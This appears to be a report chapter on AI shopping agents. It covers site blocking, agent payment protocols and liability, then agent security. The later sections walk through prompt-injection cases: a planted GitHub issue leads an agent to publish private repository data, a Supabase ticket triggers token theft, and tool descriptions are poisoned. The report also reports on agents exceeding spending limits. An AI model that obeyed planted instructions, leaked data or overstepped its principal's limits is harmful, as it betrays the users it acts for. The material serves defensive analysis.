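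Sites also remain free to block agents by technical means. The easiest method is to list unwelcome bots in a robots.txt file, as Amazon did in August 2025 for agents and crawlers from several large AI companies. But these instructions are only advisory, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Amazon's engineers also analysed network traffic and browser data to find a "digital fingerprint" for Comet's agent. Such methods require continual work, as Perplexity's quick update showed. Ropes & Gray also recommends stronger login barriers, but these do little against an agent working in a session the customer has already opened.

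The ruling may also encourage developers to get around blocks. If the user's browser accesses the site, evading a block doesn't obviously mean that the developer accesses it instead. The court didn't decide whether a block aimed at one kind of software can take away a customer's authorisation. Wu thinks it can't, because the customer's password remains valid.

Website owners can also bring other claims, including unfair competition, copyright infringement and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property, such as a server. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets, on several legal theories. Goldman understands that the brokers operated the software themselves while RMG helped disguise their requests. On those facts, a company can be liable for its part in the scheme even when its customers do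 the buying. The Ninth Circuit left open the possibility of similar claims against Perplexity.

Goldman sees drawbacks in giving websites strong rights of this kind. If people had to check every site's terms before using ordinary software, they could incur legal liability without realising it. But site owners do need ways to stop hostile traffic. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites, and some brands have complained that Amazon features their products without permission. If an objection were enough to make an agent's visit a federal offence, those brands could have used the same argument against Amazon.

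## Instant Checkout and the protocols that let agents pay

Perplexity's Comet shopped on pages that Amazon had built for people. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025, instead needed the seller's cooperation. Someone who had asked ChatGPT for gift ideas could tap "Buy" and pay without leaving the conversation. The feature ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI wrote with Stripe for placing orders on a shop's own systems. OpenAI dropped the checkout within six months, but the protocol remains, and companies have since published others that cover different parts of a purchase.

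### From "Buy" to an order

According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), American users could at first buy single items from American Etsy sellers, with more than a million Shopify merchants to follow. Sellers paid a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT took into account whether each had enabled Instant Checkout.

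OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, the documentation for sellers, sets out the sequence:

1. The shop sends OpenAI a daily file of its products, with prices and stock.
2. When the customer taps "Buy", ChatGPT sends the shop the item and quantity. The shop opens a checkout session and replies with its number, the price and the delivery options.
3. If the customer changes the address or delivery option, ChatGPT sends an update and the shop recalculates. In OpenAI's example, a $3.00 item with $0.30 tax and $1.00 standard delivery comes to $4.30. Express delivery costs $5.00, which would raise the total to $8.30.
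4. The customer confirms, and ChatGPT obtains a payment token from a payment provider.
5. ChatGPT sends the token to the shop and asks it to complete the session. The shop runs its own fraud checks, then either charges the token and creates the order or declines.
6. The shop notifies ChatGPT when it ships the order or refunds it.

Requests to create or complete a session carry a unique key, so the shop doesn't charge twice if ChatGPT has to repeat one.

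The shop remains the "merchant of record", so it takes the payment and its name appears on the card statement. It also handles refunds and chargebacks (payments a bank reverses after a customer disputes them). OpenAI passes information between the customer and the shop but is not the seller.

The payment token is much narrower than a card number. This is the part that limits its use, adapted from Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* to fit the $8.30 order:

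```json
"allowance": {
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 830,
  "currency": "usd",
  "checkout_session_id": "cs_123",
  "merchant_id": "acme_corp",
  "expires_at": "2026-02-13T12:00:00Z"
}
```

The shop can charge the token only once, for up to 830 cents, for this session and before the expiry time. A thief couldn't spend it at another shop. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Architecture*, the payment provider enforces the spending limit, so nobody has to trust the agent to respect it. But the allowance doesn't list the goods, so a shop could charge the right amount for the wrong item without breaking any of these limits.

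### What happened at Walmart

Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart executive Daniel Danker told WIRED shoppers were a third as likely to buy inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. Walmart didn't publish the underlying conversion rates.

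Danker blamed the single-item design. People fill a Walmart basket over several days and feared that buying items separately would bring five boxes instead of one. Someone who bought a television in the chat also got no reminder to add an HDMI cable. PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* reports that vitamin and protein supplements sold well, as did items expensive enough to avoid small-basket fees. These details fit Danker's explanation better than PPC Land's suggestion that shoppers didn't trust the chatbot with their money, though both could be true.

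Walmart's comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and shoppers who clicked through may have been readier to buy. Microsoft has published a more favorable figure, that shopping journeys involving its Copilot assistant led to 53% more purchases within 30 minutes. But that figure covers any journey in which Copilot took part, so it provides little evidence about checkout inside a chat. Walmart had a good reason to stay in ChatGPT, which was bringing it new customers at about twice the rate of search engines.

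In March 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* that Instant Checkout hadn't given merchants enough flexibility. It would let them use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. Walmart put its own agent, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, with a basket that syncs with the one on its website.

ACP is now also used to supply product information, and retailers' apps now use checkout sessions. *Accept a payment via ChatGPT*, a guide from the payment company Checkout.com, describes how ChatGPT calls a merchant's tool to open a session. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a creator of the standard alongside Stripe and OpenAI.

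OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet. Shops no longer have to build anything to get paid. The card network issues a substitute card number, with its own security code and expiry date, that works in an ordinary checkout (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The customer first reviews the items and total and approves them with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The approval creates a record of what the customer authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

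At launch, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use the wallet. OpenAI expects that people will eventually delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

### Which agent is calling?

Under ACP, a shop recognizes OpenAI by a key the two exchanged beforehand, and largely relies on OpenAI for who the customer is and what she approved. When an agent enters a card number at an ordinary checkout, the shop has no such key or assurance. It has to establish which agent is calling, for whom, and what that person approved, and different mechanisms have developed for each.

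Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself through its user-agent string, but any program can copy another's string. Web Bot Auth identifies agents by cryptographic signature instead. An agent's operator creates a private key for signing and a matching public key for checking signatures, then publishes the public key on the web. The agent signs selected parts of each request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) defines a header, `Signature-Agent`, that gives the location of the public key. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody has changed the signed parts or signed with a different key.

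Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted their draft, but it isn't yet a standard.

A valid signature shows who operates an agent, but a fraudster can publish a key too, so a shop needs some way to decide which operators to trust. Visa offers to help with this through its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare and launched in October 2025. The protocol uses the same kind of signature for agents that Visa has approved. The agent also indicates whether it is there to look up a product or buy it, and whether the customer already has an account with the shop. A retailer like Gap could use the stated purpose to let agents browse but not check out, without having to guess the purpose from their behaviour.

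Meta had little to gain from identifying Muse to Amazon. OpenAI, however, needs the agents that use its wallet to be able to buy from shops that don't object to them but whose fraud filters block anything automated. It therefore asks sites to recognise Web Bot Auth, according to Pogorelec, and is working with fraud-detection companies to stop them rejecting legitimate orders.

### Acting for a particular customer

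One operator may run agents for millions of people, so the shop still needs to know which person an agent represents. Delegated identity is authority that an agent gets from a person or organisation and carries in a credential. ACP supports it through OAuth, as MCP does, so an agent can get a token for the customer's account at the shop. The shop can then apply the customer's membership discount and see their past orders.

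A well-designed token identifies both the customer and the agent acting on her authority, so the shop's logs can separate orders she placed herself from those the agent placed. Many organisations don't identify their own agents separately. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities.

OAuth works well when a customer delegates to one agent, but much less well when that agent passes the job on. Suppose a shopping agent asks a second agent to compare prices, and the second asks a third to place the order. Each handover should reduce what the next agent may do, so that the price-comparison agent can't spend money. But Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard that lets a shop verify the whole chain back to the customer, so the shop may know only that the last agent holds a valid token.

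Even a perfect chain leaves a question open. It shows that the agent may buy for this customer, not that she wanted these shoes.

### Running shoes, under $120, by Friday

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to record that approval using mandates, which are signed records of what the parties agreed to. The example here follows the first published version.

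Before going to work, a customer tells her agent to buy running shoes for under $120 by Friday. The agent writes down the request as an *Intent Mandate*, which she signs with a key on her phone. The mandate can also restrict the purchase to certain merchants or product codes, require that the shop accept returns, and set an expiry time.

The agent finds a pair for $104 plus $9 for delivery, or $113 in total. The shop puts these details in a *Cart Mandate* and signs it, which commits the shop to that item at that price for a limited time. The customer isn't present to review the cart and sign her approval, so the agent compares the cart with the Intent Mandate and goes ahead if the two agree.

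The card network and the customer's bank receive a shorter record, the *Payment Mandate*. It links the payment to the cart and shows that an agent was involved and the customer was absent. The bank can use this to decide whether to ask her before paying.

| What goes wrong | Record that can expose it | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks hiking boots | Cart Mandate if she approves the cart; Intent Mandate if she is absent | She, or the software, has to notice that boots don't fit the request |
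| The cart comes to $138 | Intent Mandate, compared with the cart | The software has to find and apply the limit |
| Somebody changes the price after the shop signs | Cart Mandate | The shop's signature no longer matches |
| The shop sends a different pair | Cart Mandate | She has to complain after delivery, with the signed cart as evidence |
| An impostor orders in her name | Intent Mandate or her signed approval of the payment | The shop or bank has to know which key is really hers |

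The signatures make forgery and later changes easy to detect. Detecting that an agent bought the wrong item is much harder, because a signature can't show whether a trail shoe counts as a running shoe. Yet unsuitable purchases were the main failure in Visa's test of shopping agents.

Enforcing the price limit depends on how the mandate expresses it. Google's announcement said that an Intent Mandate could include price limits, but the first published code had no field for a maximum price, although it had separate fields for merchants, product codes, returns and expiry. A model would therefore have to interpret the $120 limit from a written description. The ACP token handles this better. With its maximum set to 12,000 cents, the payment provider could reject a $138 charge without knowing what the agent was buying. The two would work well together, since the token limits the amount and the mandate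 records the rest of the request.

"By Friday" can cause a worse problem. The customer probably meant delivery by Friday, but if the agent turns the phrase into an expiry time, it may place the order on Friday afternoon. The shoes will then arrive the following week, even though every signature is valid. She could have caught the mistake when she signed the Intent Mandate, but only if the agent had written out its interpretation and she had read it.

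None of the records would catch the agent buying a $119 pair that another shop sells for $80, since the purchase meets every condition. They also wouldn't catch a hidden instruction in a product review that steers the agent towards a particular pair within the limits. And if the agent's software draws the approval screen, a dishonest developer could show the customer one cart and have her sign another. The approval screen therefore needs to come from something the agent doesn't control, such as the phone's operating system.

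Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a related standard for proving that a consumer authorised an agent's transaction, in March 2026. PPC Land reports that Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay, which process payments for merchants, helped develop it. Their involvement matters because a mandate is useful in a dispute only if the companies that decide the dispute accept it as evidence.

### Google's Universal Commerce Protocol

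Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with large retailers and launched it in January 2026. It connects agents to a retailer's products, prices and checkout. An agent can use it to find out whether a shop has the shoes in stock, which AP2 doesn't cover. UCP can use AP2 for proof of approval, and its messages can travel over ordinary web requests or through MCP.

UCP therefore competes mainly with ACP, not with AP2 or Web Bot Auth. Walmart, Target, Shopify and Etsy have adopted it, and Axios reports that Gap agreed to use it to sell directly inside Gemini. Several of these companies also work with OpenAI. A retailer that wants customers from both ChatGPT and Gemini may have to support two standards that do much the same job. This brings back some of the duplication that shared protocols were supposed to end. Shopify's merchants mostly avoid this because Shopify handles the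 connections for them.

### Paying for a single API call

Cards are a poor way to buy something that costs one cent. A typical American online card fee is 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the seller would lose about 29 cents on each sale. Salesforce avoids this problem by billing known customers for many operations at once, but an agent that needs one weather forecast from an unfamiliar service has no account there.

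The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 for payments of this kind. The name comes from 402, "Payment Required", an error code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. An agent asks the weather service for a forecast. The service replies with code 402, a price and an address for the money. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar), and repeats its request with the payment attached. The service checks the payment, usually through an intermediary that also settles it, and returns the forecast. Nobody has to open an account or enter a card number.

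Measured use has been small. Artemis, a blockchain analytics company, reported that x402 handled about 131,000 payments a day in March 2026, worth roughly $28,000 in total. The average payment was about 21 cents, and the daily total equals 140 Muse orders at the $200 average that Zuckerberg gave. Artemis also judged that around half of the transactions were artificial, such as tests or trades that people made with themselves. The number of payments is a particularly poor measure of demand here because a program can make thousands of them for a few dollars.

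Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched an alternative, the Machine Payments Protocol, the same month. It lets an agent authorise a sum in advance and draw on it over many calls, which avoids settling each small payment separately. Visa has been working with Coinbase to make x402 compatible with Visa's own agent protocol, according to Electronic Payments International's *Visa introduces framework*. None of this shows that agents have much to buy, one call at a time, from services where their companies have no account. A company whose agents use the same weather service every day can open an account with it.

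Stablecoin payments also lack the protections of cards. If the forecast is nonsense, no bank will reverse the payment, so the agent's principal gets a refund only if the seller chooses to give one. Losing a penny hardly matters, but an agent stuck in a loop could make many such payments, so the principal should limit how much money the agent holds.

### Who bears the loss

Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary contract, card and consumer law therefore applies, and courts have hardly begun to test it on agents. For the running shoes, bought in the United States with a credit card, the likely results are:

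| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The shop sent a different pair from the one in the cart | The shop |
| The agent chose the wrong pair and the customer approved it | The customer, unless the shop accepts returns |
| The agent spent $138 without asking | Uncertain, but quite possibly the customer |
| A thief used her card details | The shop or the bank, apart from at most $50 |

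The customer is usually bound by what her agent orders. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The act lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with someone else's automated system, such as ordering 11 pairs instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. That provision doesn't fit a mistake by the customer's own agent.

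Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. An agent told to buy shoes for at most $120 clearly has some authority, but it exceeds its instructions if it spends $138. A shop that did not know about the limit could argue that the agent still appeared to have the cardholder's permission. That argument would be much weaker if the shop had received a signed Intent Mandate stating the limit.

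Debit cards and bank transfers are riskier. If a customer gives someone the means to access her account, federal rules generally treat that person's transfers as authorised, even if they go beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop them. Whether the rules also cover software is unsettled, but they help explain Bank of America's warning about giving passwords to agents.

If the goods are not what the shop agreed to deliver, the customer can dispute the charge, and the shop normally loses the money. She has no grounds for such a dispute if the shop sent exactly what her agent ordered. American law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so she depends on the shop's policy. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, she can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though she might have to pay the return postage. The seller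 then bears the cost of handling the return, even if the agent's error caused it.

When a seller accepts a card online, it usually bears the loss from fraud. If the bank authenticated the customer during the payment, such as with a code or fingerprint, card rules often move the loss to the bank. Signed approvals could have a similar effect if the card networks write them into their rules. The approvals would also make it harder for a customer to deny a purchase she had approved without reading.

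These arrangements assign little responsibility to the agent's developer. ACP leaves refunds and chargebacks to the seller, and developers' terms of service commonly limit what they owe their users. A customer could sue over a badly made agent, but a lawsuit would not make sense for a purchase as small as a pair of shoes. American Express has gone further than the law requires by offering purchase protection for registered agents. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not cover the cost of the wrong shoes.

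## GitHub's agent connector: hidden instructions in the data a service returns

A valid token or signed mandate can't show whether an agent acted on its principal's request or on instructions hidden in something it read. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that such instructions could be used to steal private data from GitHub, where many software developers keep their code. A stranger could get a developer's own agent to publish the contents of private projects that the stranger had no access to.

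### From a public bug report to private files

GitHub stores code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. GitHub provides an MCP server through which agents can read issues, open files and propose changes. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent can see private repositories because it works through the user's account.

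Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test on a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The researchers filed an issue in the game's repository that contained instructions for an agent. Then, as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied details from them into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. The details included the names of private projects, a salary and a plan to move to South America.

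| Step | Whose rights apply | Why GitHub allows it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger files an issue on the game | The stranger's | Anyone may file one |
| The agent reads the issue | The owner's | The owner may read it |
| The agent opens a private repository | The owner's | The owner may open it |
| The agent posts a pull request on the game | The owner's | The owner may post one |
| The stranger reads the pull request | The stranger's | Anyone may read it |

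The stranger never stole a token or logged in as the owner, and Invariant found no flaw in the server's code. Invariant sells tools for detecting such attacks, so it had a reason to make the result sound alarming. But the set-up was ordinary, and the owner's request was harmless.

### Why the permission checks passed

A permission check determines whether an account may perform an operation. The owner's account may read the private repositories, so the request succeeds. The login is also valid, because the owner let the agent use the account. But as with the disputed refund, neither check shows who prompted the request. The agent is a confused deputy, because it uses the owner's powers for someone who lacks them.

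Conventional software normally treats the text of an issue as data to store or display. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a language model receives the owner's request and the issue as one sequence of tokens, and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in input such as a web form entry. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equally dependable way to keep the two apart.

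### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Besides sending an email, an agent can load an image from the attacker's website using an address that contains the stolen data, or give the user a link that sends the data when clicked. GitHub's server met all three conditions by itself.

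Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, discusses a similar attack on Supabase's connector, using a scenario from the security company General Analysis. A business keeps its customers' support messages in a Supabase database, and a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor's database key is exempt from the rules that normally limit which rows each user can see. Cursor follows instructions written in one of the tickets, reads a private table of access tokens and copies the contents into the ticket, where the customer who wrote it can see them.

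The risk also depends on configuration. Supabase lets developers choose which groups of tools an agent gets, so they could give it only the documentation tools.

| Condition | Full access | Read-only access | Documentation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Yes, the access tokens | Yes | No |
| Untrusted content | Yes, customers' messages | Yes | Little, since Supabase publishes the documentation |
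| A way to send data out | Yes, a reply on the ticket | Not through the database | Only search terms, which go to Supabase |

An agent connected only to the documentation has no private data for an attacker to steal. If the user also connects an email account, the agent gets private messages, text from strangers and a way to send data out. A web browser would give the read-only agent a new way to leak data. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode. Errico and colleagues give the example of a product manager who connects one agent to a data warehouse, email and a customer support system. An instruction planted in any of these could direct the agent to the data in all three.

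Supabase objected that MCP doesn't bypass its row-level rules, while General Analysis wrote that the agent's key did bypass them. Both descriptions are defensible, because the database enforced its rules on every account they covered, but they didn't cover the agent's key. Pomerium, which sells access-control software, calls this a confused deputy problem and likewise notes that the agent violated no database permissions. Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, so this case, like GitHub's, shows a possible attack rather than one known to have happened.

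Willison's conditions apply only to data theft. An agent that can delete records or pay refunds could do harm without sending any data out. At the shop with the broken mug, an agent could do harm if it read untrusted text and was able to pay refunds.

### Instructions in a tool's description

In both cases the service was legitimate and the harmful text arrived as data. Someone who controls an MCP server can instead put instructions in a tool's description, a method called tool poisoning. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the model treats descriptions as trusted context when it decides which tool to call. The model receives the descriptions with the list of tools, so a poisoned one can affect a task even if the agent never calls that tool. The time server that AgentBound couldn't stop worked this way.

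An attacker needs only a GitHub account to plant an instruction in GitHub's data. To poison a tool description, the attacker must control a server that the victim has connected, but then doesn't have to wait for the agent to read a particular bug report.

Descriptions are also easier to inspect because a server has a limited number of them. A company can read them all before connecting and block any later change until someone has reviewed it. Reviewing changes matters because a server can turn malicious after people trust it, as the unofficial Postmark server did. A popular public project can't have someone approve every new bug report before an agent sees it, especially if the agent is meant to save people from reading them.

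### What the defences cost

The most dependable defence is to give the agent less access. Supabase's read-only mode runs the agent's queries as a database user that can't write anything. It also switches off the tools that create projects, deploy code or change the database's structure, so the agent can diagnose a fault but not repair it.

An access token limited to a single repository would have kept the GitHub agent out of the private ones. Invariant suggests a more flexible rule that lets an agent use any repository, but only one per session. Either restriction makes bugs harder to fix if the public game depends on a private code library, because a fix might require changes to both. And restricting an agent to one project doesn't help when the project contains both strangers' text and private data, as the Supabase database did. Supabase itself advises never connecting agents to live data,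 and using a development or anonymised copy instead. That works well for building software, but a support team needs live data to answer customers' tickets.

Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the agent. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode that hides text in public repositories if its author doesn't have permission to change the code. This would have hidden the planted issue, but also every genuine bug report from an outsider. GitHub therefore lists sorting issues and detecting spam as jobs that need lockdown off, which are obvious jobs to give an agent on a busy public project. The mode can also let untrusted text through by mistake. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a fault in which the server reused one user's access information when deciding what was safe to show another.

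GitHub also removes invisible characters and hidden formatting by default. This barely affects users, but it does not remove instructions written in plain view. Supabase found that wrapping query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

For developers who run the whole system themselves, Supabase recommends a stricter separation called CaMeL, which uses two models. One plans the work from the user's request, and the other reads the untrusted text but can't act on it, so a planted instruction can't add a step to the plan. However, this is awkward for requests such as "fix whatever the latest bug report describes", because the right steps depend on what the report contains.

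A person can also approve each action. Claude Desktop asks before every tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the agent before it opened a private repository. But Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow", and Supabase warns that people get tired of approving requests. Asking only about consequential actions should reduce this fatigue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace applications, with and without a written policy on when the model must ask the user.

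| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model and much less to the newer one, whose data leaks didn't fall at all. These tests used ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, so they measure carelessness more than resistance to an attacker. The model also decides when the policy applies, so text that can trick it into taking an action might also trick it into not asking first.

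A service can also check the data an agent sends out. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, which it blocks unless the user overrides the block. The scan rarely interferes with legitimate work, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the leak in Invariant's test, because a salary or a plan to emigrate doesn't look like an access token. Blocking all public posts and outside web addresses would be more effective, and Willison reports that vendors usually fixed flaws of this kind by blocking the route the data could leave by. But this would also prevent the GitHub agent from publishing a bug fix.

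Training the model to resist injections doesn't remove any of the agent's functions. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used its prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. It continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra, which failed to resist 0.21% of indirect injections in OpenAI's internal test, down from 3.77%. The test also used GPT-Red's attacks, so the result may overstate how well the model resists attackers who work differently.

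### How often attacks succeed

The results below come from other tests and give a broader picture. Anthropic published those for Claude Opus 5 in its July 2026 system card, and OpenAI published the one for Astra in September. The security company Gray Swan supplied the attacks for the first two tests. It also supplied Shade, the automated attacker used in the coding and computer use tests. Anthropic developed the browser test. The Claude figures are for the model with extended reasoning on.

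| Test | Model and safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,130 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tools | Opus 5, none added | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| 1,810 selected attacks on the same kinds of work | Astra, safeguards on | 8.5% within 15 |
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 5, none added | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Coding: the same | Opus 5, incoming text checked | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
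| Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 5, none added | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 5, none added | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| Browser: the same | Opus 5, auto mode | No successes |

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe. The larger set was probably harder, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time on the smaller set and 27.0% on the larger.

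In the coding tests, only about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, but a persistent attacker eventually got through in a third of the scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the details of their target's set-up and risk detection if they keep trying. However, they don't have to keep trying against the same agent, because many agents may read the same public page. If 10,000 did, a success rate of 0.2% would mean about 20 successful attacks.

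Even so, models have improved quickly. Attacks on the previous model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 7.03% of the coding attempts, more than twelve times the rate for Opus 5. In 2025, Willison called a 95% detection rate a failing grade for web security, and the best models now do far better than that. The Opus 5 figures aren't the latest, since a stronger Claude model was released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card.

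Auto mode, the safeguard in the last row, checks incoming text and separately blocks dangerous outgoing actions. Its perfect score prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a firm hired by Anthropic also recorded no successful attacks in 720 runs against auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that a researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small trial. A score of zero is therefore good evidence that a safeguard stops the attacks tested, but much weaker evidence that it will stop one designed later.

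### Service, agent maker or user

Invariant argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server and that the fix has to come from the agent system. GitHub's later changes show that a service can still do a lot to help. GitHub knows who wrote each comment and whether that person has a role in the project, so it can separate outsiders' text from the team's. It also decides how narrow a token can be and which protections are on by default. At launch, developers had to turn on lockdown mode themselves. Supabase, similarly, recommends read-only access but doesn't require it. Its documentation presented read-only mode as a way to prevent accidental changes, so Willison wanted it to warn users explicitly about data theft.

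The agent's maker can see all the connected services at once. GitHub cannot tell that an agent has just read a confidential email, but the agent's software can detect that text from the email is about to go into a public pull request. The maker also controls when the agent asks for approval, and often which model it uses. The maker should therefore bear most of the responsibility for data flows between services.

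Willison tells users to avoid combining the three conditions and not to expect vendors to protect them, which is sound advice for people who understand it. But Errico and colleagues point out that MCP lets people connect systems without an engineer reviewing the result, and that someone who installs a support connector may not realise that strangers' messages can now reach the agent. Supabase first disputed the set-up of the General Analysis scenario, then accepted that many people now build software with AI directly on live databases, with no security team, and that it had to help them do so as safely as possible. A product manager can reasonably decide whether an agent needs the payroll records, but shouldn't have to work out that a support ticket could give a stranger access to them.

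## Asana, ServiceNow and Salesloft Drift: agent access in the wrong hands

An attacker doesn't need to trick a model if the access built for agents is faulty. In four incidents disclosed between June 2025 and January 2026, a service mixed up its customers' data, a login accepted the wrong person, thieves stole a chat agent's tokens, and a connector began spying on its users. Two of these incidents were real thefts, unlike the GitHub leak, which was a demonstration by researchers.

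| Incident | What failed | Scale | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana's MCP server, May–June 2025 | Separation of customers' data | About 1,000 customers | None made public |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Safekeeping of access tokens | Over 700 organisations | Bulk theft of sales and support records |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Review of a connector's code | About 1,500 downloads a week | Secret copying of email |
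| ServiceNow, fixed October 2025 | Authentication | No count published | None known at disclosure |

### Asana: a fault between customers

Asana makes software that companies use to plan projects and assign tasks. On 1 May 2025 it released an MCP server through which an assistant could handle requests such as "Find all my incomplete tasks due this week", an example from Asana's documentation. On 4 June the company discovered that the server could show people data from other companies. The data could include task details, comments and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). Lyons reports in The Register that Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June and didn't explain the coding error. Adversa AI, a security company, says Asana notified customers directly on 16 June, twelve days after the discovery. Customers then had to reconnect their assistants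 by hand.

A service like Asana keeps many companies' data in one shared system, so it has to limit every lookup to the company making the request. Asana hasn't said how this went wrong, but such mistakes are easy to make. For example, a server might save its answer to "Show me the status of the Q2 Planning project" and index it only by the wording of the question. If someone at another company then asked the same question about their own Q2 Planning project, they could get the first company's answer, even though both users had logged in with valid tokens.

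This was an ordinary software fault that can also happen on a website, but agents may make it harder to notice. A person who opens a page and finds a rival's project knows something is wrong, whereas an assistant might include the rival's deadline in a summary without anyone noticing.

Shorter-lived tokens would have made no difference. Narrow permissions probably helped, since the exposure was limited to what the MCP user had permission to see, according to Asana's notice, quoted by UpGuard (2025). A company whose only connected employee worked on one project therefore seems to have risked less than one whose administrator had connected. The most useful control would have been to enforce the separation between customers in the database, beneath the MCP server, so that a mistake in a new interface couldn't bypass it. Asana could also test this separation by setting up two fictional companies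 and having each request the other's tasks.

BeyondMachines, which tracks security incidents, reports that the flaw had existed since launch. Adversa AI describes 34 days of data "bleeding between orgs", while Asana told customers only that the bug could have exposed their information. Both companies had an interest in how they worded this, since Adversa AI sells security for AI systems and Asana had customers to reassure. There seems to be no public figure for how much data outsiders actually saw.

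### ServiceNow: a stranger with an employee's powers

ServiceNow's Virtual Agent is a chatbot that employees use to get help from departments such as IT. Other programs can send it messages through an API, and it can pass tasks to ServiceNow's AI agents. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, reported that someone without a login could use the API to impersonate an employee and do whatever that employee was allowed to do.

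The interface accepted a secret that was the same for every customer, then took an email address as proof of who was writing. An attacker could therefore get in without the employee's password or any second login step. Costello showed that an attacker impersonating an administrator could have an AI agent create a new account with full powers, which would keep working after the flaw was fixed.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October by updating most of the systems it hosts and giving patches to partners and customers who host their own. It published its advisory in January 2026, when there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026). The delay of about ten weeks gave customers time to install the update before attackers could read about the flaw, but customers who were slow to update didn't know how urgent it was.

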